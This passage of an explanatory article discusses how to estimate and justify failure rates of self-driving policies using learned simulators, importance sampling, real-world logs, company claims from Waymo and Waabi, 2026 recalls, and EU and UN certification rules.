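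They first ran adaptive stress testing in a simple simulator until it found a collision. Then they replayed the disturbances in the accurate simulator to get a sequence of states, and trained a searcher starting ten steps before the end of that sequence. From there the searcher has only a few disturbances left to choose, so a nearby failure is relatively easy to find. Each time the searcher found one, they moved the starting point back four steps, until it could cause a failure from the beginning. If it found no failure from five starting points in a row, they rejected the original collision as spurious. Since the early attempts are short, this often takes little computation.

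The tested policy was a simple driver model approaching a pedestrian at 25 miles per hour. Each row below gives the number of simulation steps it took to find a failure with a different pair of simulators.

| What the simple simulator got wrong | Steps in the simple simulator | Steps in the accurate one | Accurate simulator alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps five times too long | 25,600 | 19,760 | 44,800 |
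| State rounded to one decimal | 57,200 | 13,320 | 46,800 |
| No filtering of noisy measurements | 112,000 | 18,600 | 44,800 |
| Much simpler model of perception | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 |

The algorithm needed between 5% and 44% as many accurate steps as a search from scratch. In the first three rows the total number of steps went up, so the algorithm saves time there only if the simple simulator is much faster. Starting with the searcher already trained in the simple simulator cut the accurate steps to as little as 6%, but Koren and colleagues also saw cases where this searcher never found a failure and an untrained one did. They report one number for each method and don't report how much it varies between repeated runs.

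In DriveSim, NVIDIA's detailed driving simulator, the method also found a failure in 4,060 steps, which took ten hours. At that speed, a search from scratch that needed 44,800 steps would take more than four days.

Koren and colleagues warn that the method doesn't estimate a failure probability. It searches only near the failures that the simple simulator can produce, so it can miss failures that have no counterpart in that simulator. A tester can still use its results to build a proposal distribution for importance sampling, preferably with some samples drawn directly from $p$ mixed in.

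The algorithm also needs a reference system that can start in the middle of a rollout. A physics simulator can usually do this, but a tester can't easily place a real car at full speed a few metres from a pedestrian with the policy's memory in the right state.

### What reference runs cannot correct

Importance sampling outside the simulator requires the tester to produce the disturbances drawn from $q$. On a test track, testers can have the front car brake on command, drop camera frames with a program and wet the road with a hose, but they can't produce a chosen gust of wind or make other road users behave as a sampled network would. Badithela and colleagues found that even lighting and object placement were hard to control precisely, and that repeated trials from the same starting position could end differently.

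The tester can still use the estimate when a disturbance can't be set, as long as it occurs at its natural rate during the tests. Its factor then cancels from the weight, so the tester doesn't need to know the rate. But the variance is higher, because a tester who has to wait for slippery roads sees only 2.5 crashes in 1,000 runs, as in the second row of the earlier table. A dry test track in summer doesn't reproduce the natural rate of slippery roads.

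Some disturbances, such as the noise in the video model that Seo and colleagues searched, exist only inside the simulator, so a tester cannot reproduce them physically. If a search over this noise produces a video of a crash, the tester can still recreate the visible conditions, such as a wet floor or a badly placed cup. But the weight $p/q$ applies only to the noise, so the tester needs a separate probability model for such scenes to weight the recreated one.

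Safety also limits the tests. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (Khor and Weng, 2025), which tested walking policies on humanoid robots, describes real experiments as potentially costly, unsafe and unpredictable. Importance sampling adds to the danger because a good proposal causes many failures. With the best proposal in the table above, 125 cars crash in 1,000 runs. Testers can use soft targets in place of cars and people, or stop a run once a collision is unavoidable. Both change the test a little. For example, a foam car may look different to the policy's camera.

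Reference runs also don't correct errors in $p$. They show what happens after a given set of disturbances, but the weights still depend on the tester's estimate of how often those disturbances occur. In the earlier example with halved event probabilities, the estimate would still be an eighth of the true value, regardless of the results on the test track. Khor and Weng point out that in practice nobody knows the real-world distribution explicitly, and that testers can only approximate the simulator's distribution. Correcting $p$ requires records of ordinary operation, such as how often roads are slippery and whether front cars brake harder on them.

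Because of these difficulties, many testers use a physics simulator as the reference. It can produce any disturbance it models, restart from any state and simulate as many crashes as necessary. But the estimate is then unbiased only for the failure probability in the physics simulator. Badithela and colleagues report that such simulators get contact physics and friction wrong, among other things, and both matter for grasping and braking. In one of their tests, results from a carefully matched physics simulator had about zero correlation with results from the real robot.

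A tester with all three systems can write the real failure probability as

$$\mu_{\text{real}} = \mu_{\text{sim}} + (\mu_{\text{phys}} - \mu_{\text{sim}}) + (\mu_{\text{real}} - \mu_{\text{phys}}).$$

Many runs in the physics simulator can make the first bracket precise, but the second still needs real runs. If 1,000 real runs drawn from $p$ show no disagreement with the physics simulator, the real failure probability could still be up to 0.3 percentage points higher than in the physics simulator, a gap 3,000 times as large as a target of $10^{-6}$.

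## Stating and judging a failure-rate claim

A developer who says that a policy fails once in a million trips has made many choices to arrive at that number, and a reader can't judge it without knowing them. For the running example, a full report would fit in a small table:

| What to report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition of failure | The gap to the car in front reaches zero during one trip of fixed length |
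| Nominal distribution | Hard braking, a slippery patch and dropped frames, independent, each with probability 0.01; frequencies from 10,000 recorded trips |
| Simulator and training data | Version 7, trained on the same 10,000 trips, which contain no crash |
| Estimate and sampling interval | 125 crashes in 1,000 weighted runs, giving $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$ (95% interval $0.84$ to $1.16 \times 10^{-6}$) |
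| Evidence on simulator error | 200 further runs from the same proposal, repeated on a test track, with the same outcome every time |
| Found failures confirmed | All 25 simulated crashes among those 200 runs |

The sampling interval is the easiest entry to calculate, but it leaves out most of the uncertainty. The event probabilities come from the recorded trips, and their product is uncertain by about 17%, twice the sampling error. The track tests might also have missed some crashes. About 25 of the 200 repeated runs combine hard braking and a slippery patch with a working camera. None of these runs crashed, but if such trips don't all end the same way, up to 11% of them could crash. Trips of this kind have a probability of about $10^{-4}$, so their crashes could add $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ to the failure probability, eleven times the estimate.

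The share of confirmed failures can be misleading when failures have different weights. If the simulator also had the spurious two-event crash described earlier, half of the crashes in this test would be real, but they would contribute only 1% of the estimate because each spurious crash would have 99 times the weight of a real one. The report should include the confirmed share of the estimate as well as of the crashes. It should also include how the tester chose which failures to replay, because picking the most plausible ones raises the confirmed share.

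### A ceiling on the claim

Let $U$ be the event that a trip meets a situation the simulator does not represent, such as a load falling off the truck in front. Every failure in the reference system happens either with $U$ or without it, so

$$\mu_{\text{ref}} = \Pr(F \text{ and not } U) + \Pr(F \text{ and } U) \le \Pr(F \text{ and not } U) + \Pr(U).$$

The inequality holds because failing in an unrepresented situation can't be more probable than meeting one. The simulator can help estimate the first term, subject to its errors, but it can't provide the second. The tester needs logs from ordinary operation to estimate that term.

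If 100,000 logged episodes contain no unrepresented situation, the rule of three puts $\Pr(U)$ below $3 \times 10^{-5}$. Suppose the simulator gives a failure probability of $10^{-6}$ and is exactly right about everything it represents. The true failure probability could still be as high as $3.1 \times 10^{-5}$, so the simulator result does not support a claim of $10^{-6}$. Making the policy ten times safer in the simulator would lower this upper bound only to $3.01 \times 10^{-5}$.

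To support a claim of $10^{-6}$, with half of it allotted to each term, the tester would need about six million episodes without an unrepresented situation. Finding any such situations raises the bound, which is about $10^{-4}$ for five in 100,000 episodes.

The log used for this ceiling can come from other drivers, whereas getting a bound of $3 \times 10^{-5}$ without a simulator would take 100,000 failure-free trips by the policy itself. Whether a load falls off a truck hardly depends on who is driving behind it, so recordings from human drivers or older software count too, provided they cover the roads and conditions in which the policy will drive.

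A tester can also lower the second term by showing that the policy usually handles unfamiliar situations safely. If it stops safely in nine out of ten of them, the term falls by a factor of ten. But the evidence would have to come from trials outside the simulator, and testers can only stage situations they have thought of.

### Recognising an unrepresented situation

To count unrepresented situations, a tester has to recognise them in the log. The log must be separate from the simulator's training data, because a simulator may reproduce an episode it trained on and still fail on a similar new one. The tester can feed the recorded actions into the simulator and compare its predictions with the recorded outcomes. A large error suggests that the simulator does not represent the situation. This is safer than relying on disagreement among several models, which Khan and Šiljak found can fall even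 as the error rises.

Even this check can miss important gaps, because a recording shows only the consequences of the actions the driver took. If every recorded driver stopped at the edge of a flood, a simulator could predict all those episodes well and still show a car driving safely through deep water.

If the check catches a share $c$ of unrepresented situations, finding none in $n$ episodes bounds their rate at about $3/(cn)$ instead of $3/n$. With a check that catches one in ten, 100,000 episodes without a detection give a bound of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ instead of $3 \times 10^{-5}$. Measuring $c$ requires examples of unrepresented situations, and the ones that testers know about are probably easier to catch than the rest. False alarms are a smaller problem, but if the check flags 1% of ordinary episodes, people have to review about 1,000 of the 100,000.

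The Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists use to judge how many species they have yet to see, is calculated from the training log. The tester sorts the episodes into kinds, counts the kinds that appear exactly once, and divides that count by the number of episodes to estimate the chance that the next episode will be of a new kind. With 40 such kinds in 100,000 episodes, the chance is about $4 \times 10^{-4}$. The result depends heavily on how finely the tester divides the kinds. For example, if "rain" is a single kind, a flood may not count as new.

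### Waymo and the question of ground truth

In February 2026, Waymo presented the Waymo World Model, which generates camera images and lidar data for its driving software. The model is built on Genie 3, a general video world model from Google DeepMind. Waymo argues that a simulator trained only on a company's own driving learns from limited experience, whereas Genie 3's training on a huge variety of videos lets engineers simulate situations the fleet has never encountered. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Engineers can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would record.

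This is a reasonable argument that broad training can make $\Pr(U)$ smaller. But the announcement gives no failure rates or measurements of how closely the simulation matches reality. Internet videos also don't show how often a Waymo car will encounter a flood. And if the fleet has never encountered an elephant, its recordings can't show whether the simulated lidar returns from one are right.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on AI safety, raised this problem in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*: "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former safety adviser at NHTSA, objected to using simulated data both to build world models and to validate them, and said companies do too little testing.

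Waymo answered with its safety record. It reports that over 127 million miles without a human driver, its cars had a tenth as many crashes causing serious injury or death as human drivers would have had. These real-world miles are much better evidence of the cars' safety than any simulation. But they don't show how accurate the simulator is, because Waymo has not published simulated crash rates to compare with them. A company could provide evidence of its simulator's accuracy by publishing a predicted rate of minor collisions before it launches in a new city, then reporting the actual rate a year later.

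### Waabi's 99.7%

Waabi, another self-driving company, does publish a comparison with reality. Its founder, Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, describes a test that starts with a recorded drive. Waabi builds a digital copy of the scene, including the other vehicles, the weather and the road surface. The same release of the driving software then drives in the copy, typically for tens of seconds, and Waabi compares the two paths:

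$$\text{realism score} = (1 - \text{average relative distance}) \times 100.$$

Waabi World, the company's simulator, scored 99.7%. Urtasun rejects the common alternative of comparing overall statistics, such as how often the vehicle brakes hard, because these can match for the wrong reasons. The hard-braking rates could be equal even if the simulated vehicle brakes for pedestrians who aren't there and the real one brakes for scraps of tyre. Comparing matched drives avoids this problem and tests what affects the policy rather than how good the images look.

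The score is still very different from a failure rate. Urtasun does not give the number of tests or say what the distance is relative to. If it is relative to the distance travelled, 0.3% is about 1.7 metres for a truck that travels 580 metres in 20 seconds at 65 mph. An error of that size hardly matters along the road, but sideways it could put the truck in the next lane.

An average can also hide the cases that matter most. If 997 of 1,000 simulated drives match perfectly and the other three have a relative distance of 1, the score is 99.7%. Urtasun's five examples are lane changes, merges and a motorway exit, with scores from 99.0% to 99.8%. They are evidence that the simulator reproduces ordinary driving. Evidence about crashes would require pairs in which the real vehicle crashed or nearly did, and those pairs should be scored separately.

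Urtasun told Axios that companies should have to prove a simulator's realism before regulators rely on simulated driving tests. That is sensible, but the proof has to cover the failures that the simulator is meant to count.

### Two research systems

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) presents a video model that generates camera images in real time as a policy drives. A separate program, AlpaSim, moves the vehicles and supplies a map with boxes for the road users, which OmniDreams turns into realistic video. An error in a crash rate could therefore come from the images or from the simulated traffic, so a report should give the versions of both programs.

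NVIDIA ran standard detectors on 1,000 held-out clips to test whether the images showed the vehicles and lane lines that the map specified. A simulator's video needs to match the map, but this test doesn't measure how often a policy crashes. The training data also give extra weight to rare weather, construction zones and complicated traffic. That should improve the simulation of those scenes, but it means their frequency in the data can't serve as $p$.

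NVIDIA also turned the model into a driving policy. In simulated scenes reconstructed from real recordings, it collided in 4.2% of cases, versus 6.9% for a larger NVIDIA policy. The test covered 574 scenes, so these rates correspond to about 24 and 40 collisions if each scene ran once. Most of the difference was in rear collisions (3.0% versus 5.3%), while frontal collision rates were nearly the same (0.9% versus 1.0%). How much the improvement would matter on the road depends on whether the simulated car behind brakes as a real driver would.

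*World Engine* (2026) describes a method for training policies on dangerous situations. The method finds recorded scenes where the current policy would crash or leave the road, reconstructs them in 3D, and uses a learned traffic model to create variations. It then trains the policy on these variations with reinforcement learning. On a production driving system trained on more than 80,000 hours of driving, this cut the collision rate by up to 45.5% in a simulated test of over 10,000 scenarios. The improved policy also drove 200 kilometres on real roads without anyone having to take over.

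The simulated result is good evidence of progress on those scenarios. It doesn't give a failure probability, because that also depends on how often each scenario occurs. The road test is too short to add much. By the rule of three, 200 kilometres without a disengagement is consistent with a rate as high as one every 67 kilometres.

### Two recalls in 2026

Waymo's recalls provide some evidence from outside the simulator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood, in San Antonio, swept the car away but nobody was hurt. Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive the same day the car was lost. The recall covered 3,791 driving systems, and Waymo was still developing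 a final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a second recall, which covered 3,871 systems that could drive on freeways without a human. In Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put mitigations in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed these events to the software failing to recognise the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. It restricted freeway driving again, and all the affected vehicles had new software by 29 June.

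These events show that Waymo's testing as a whole, including simulation, did not prevent the failures. Neither report mentions simulation, so they don't show why. The simulator may have lacked these situations, engineers may not have tested them, or a test may have produced the same behaviour without anyone counting it as a failure. The recalls are therefore weak evidence about the Waymo World Model, which can at least generate pictures of floods.

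They do show what a simulator would need to get right. In San Antonio, the car detected the water, so a realistic image of a flood would not have been enough to reveal the danger. The simulation would also have had to show the car losing control, or the tester would have had to count driving into deep water as a failure. The construction report describes no collisions, so a test that counted only crashes could have missed the whole problem. Failures across a fleet with the same software are also not independent, as when seven cars made similar mistakes in one day.

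### What regulators ask of virtual tests

The most detailed official rules are in the EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles, which EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, publishes in full. Part 4 of its Annex III covers the credibility of a "virtual toolchain", the set of simulation tools that a manufacturer uses as evidence. The manufacturer has to:

- store every version used to produce certification data, and be able to trace each result to its version;
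- document the data used to validate the simulation, and show that they cover what it is supposed to simulate;
- identify the parameters that affect the results most;
- compare simulated and real results, using measures and thresholds chosen in advance;
- estimate the uncertainty in the inputs, the parameters and the structure of the model, carry it through to the results, and add safety margins where necessary.

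The manufacturer must also try to separate random variation from lack of knowledge. For simulated drivers, this means separating variation in how drivers behave from uncertainty about how they behave. Approval authorities review the documentation and may run their own physical tests.

These rules cover most of the table at the start of this section, but they don't specify how accurate a simulator has to be. Manufacturers propose and justify the tolerance. The regulation also requires enough validation scenarios to ensure that the toolchain performs the same way in other scenarios. No known test can ensure this for rare failures in a learned simulator.

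A footnote in Annex II suggests a target of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, though manufacturers may use other measures. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target through road testing alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for 100 cars running day and night. Manufacturers therefore have a strong reason to rely on simulation, even though no one has validated a learned simulator at rates anywhere near this low.

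After approval, manufacturers must report serious incidents and describe any unanticipated scenarios that led them to modify the system. These reports could help estimate $\Pr(U)$ if they also included hours driven. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for automated valet parking in March but did not change the credibility requirements.

The United Nations now has rules too, adopted by its vehicle forum on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 are for countries with different systems of vehicle certification. Regulation No. 185 takes effect, on the date in its text, in every participating country that has not objected or opted out (United Nations, 2026). In the United States,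 NHTSA (2026) asked for public comment on the draft of the Global Technical Regulation, including how it might relate to future domestic rules.

Both texts are built around a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. The drafts rely more on the safety case, safety management and in-service monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The January draft required manufacturers to show that their simulation tools are credible, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* reports. A 10 June proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would require them to document the scope and limitations of each toolchain.

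The strictness of the UN rules will depend on their interpretation. The accompanying guidance, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), was still a draft when the forum adopted the rules. A safety case can accommodate a learned simulator more easily than a fixed test can, but the assessor has to decide whether the evidence supports the claimed failure rate.

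### Testing again after an update

A failure probability belongs to one policy in one set of conditions, so an update to the policy can invalidate it. If the old and new policies run under the same disturbances, their failure probabilities can differ by at most the probability that their outcomes differ:

$$|\mu_{\text{new}} - \mu_{\text{old}}| \le \Pr(\text{the outcomes differ}).$$

Suppose a developer runs both versions on 10,000 matched trips drawn from $p$ and gets the same outcome every time. By the rule of three, the failure probability could still have risen by as much as $3 \times 10^{-4}$. That increase would matter little for a policy that fails in 1% of trips, but the test can't show that a claimed failure rate of $10^{-6}$ still holds.

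Rerunning the old failures can check whether a fix worked, but it can't show that the new policy is safer overall, because the engineers may have trained the policy on those failures and it may have new ones elsewhere. A proposal distribution fitted to the old policy's failures may also rarely produce the new ones, so the tester should search again, refit the proposal and draw fresh disturbances for the estimate.

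An update to the simulator can change the estimated failure probability even if the policy stays the same, so a developer who updates both at once should also run the old policy in the new simulator. Suppose the estimate is $4 \times 10^{-6}$ for the old policy in the old simulator and $1 \times 10^{-6}$ for the new policy in the new one. If the old policy gets $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$ in the new simulator, most of the fourfold drop came from the simulator.

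More training data can also make a simulator worse at showing failures, as it did for the smaller DreamDojo model. The tester must therefore repeat the comparisons with the reference system and recheck the logs for unrepresented situations. The recordings remain useful, so this mostly takes computation rather than more driving.

Changing where the cars operate also changes the failure probability, even with the same software. When Waymo kept its cars off roads with a high risk of flooding, it changed the nominal distribution but not the policy's response to deep water. An estimate made under those restrictions would no longer apply once Waymo lifted them.
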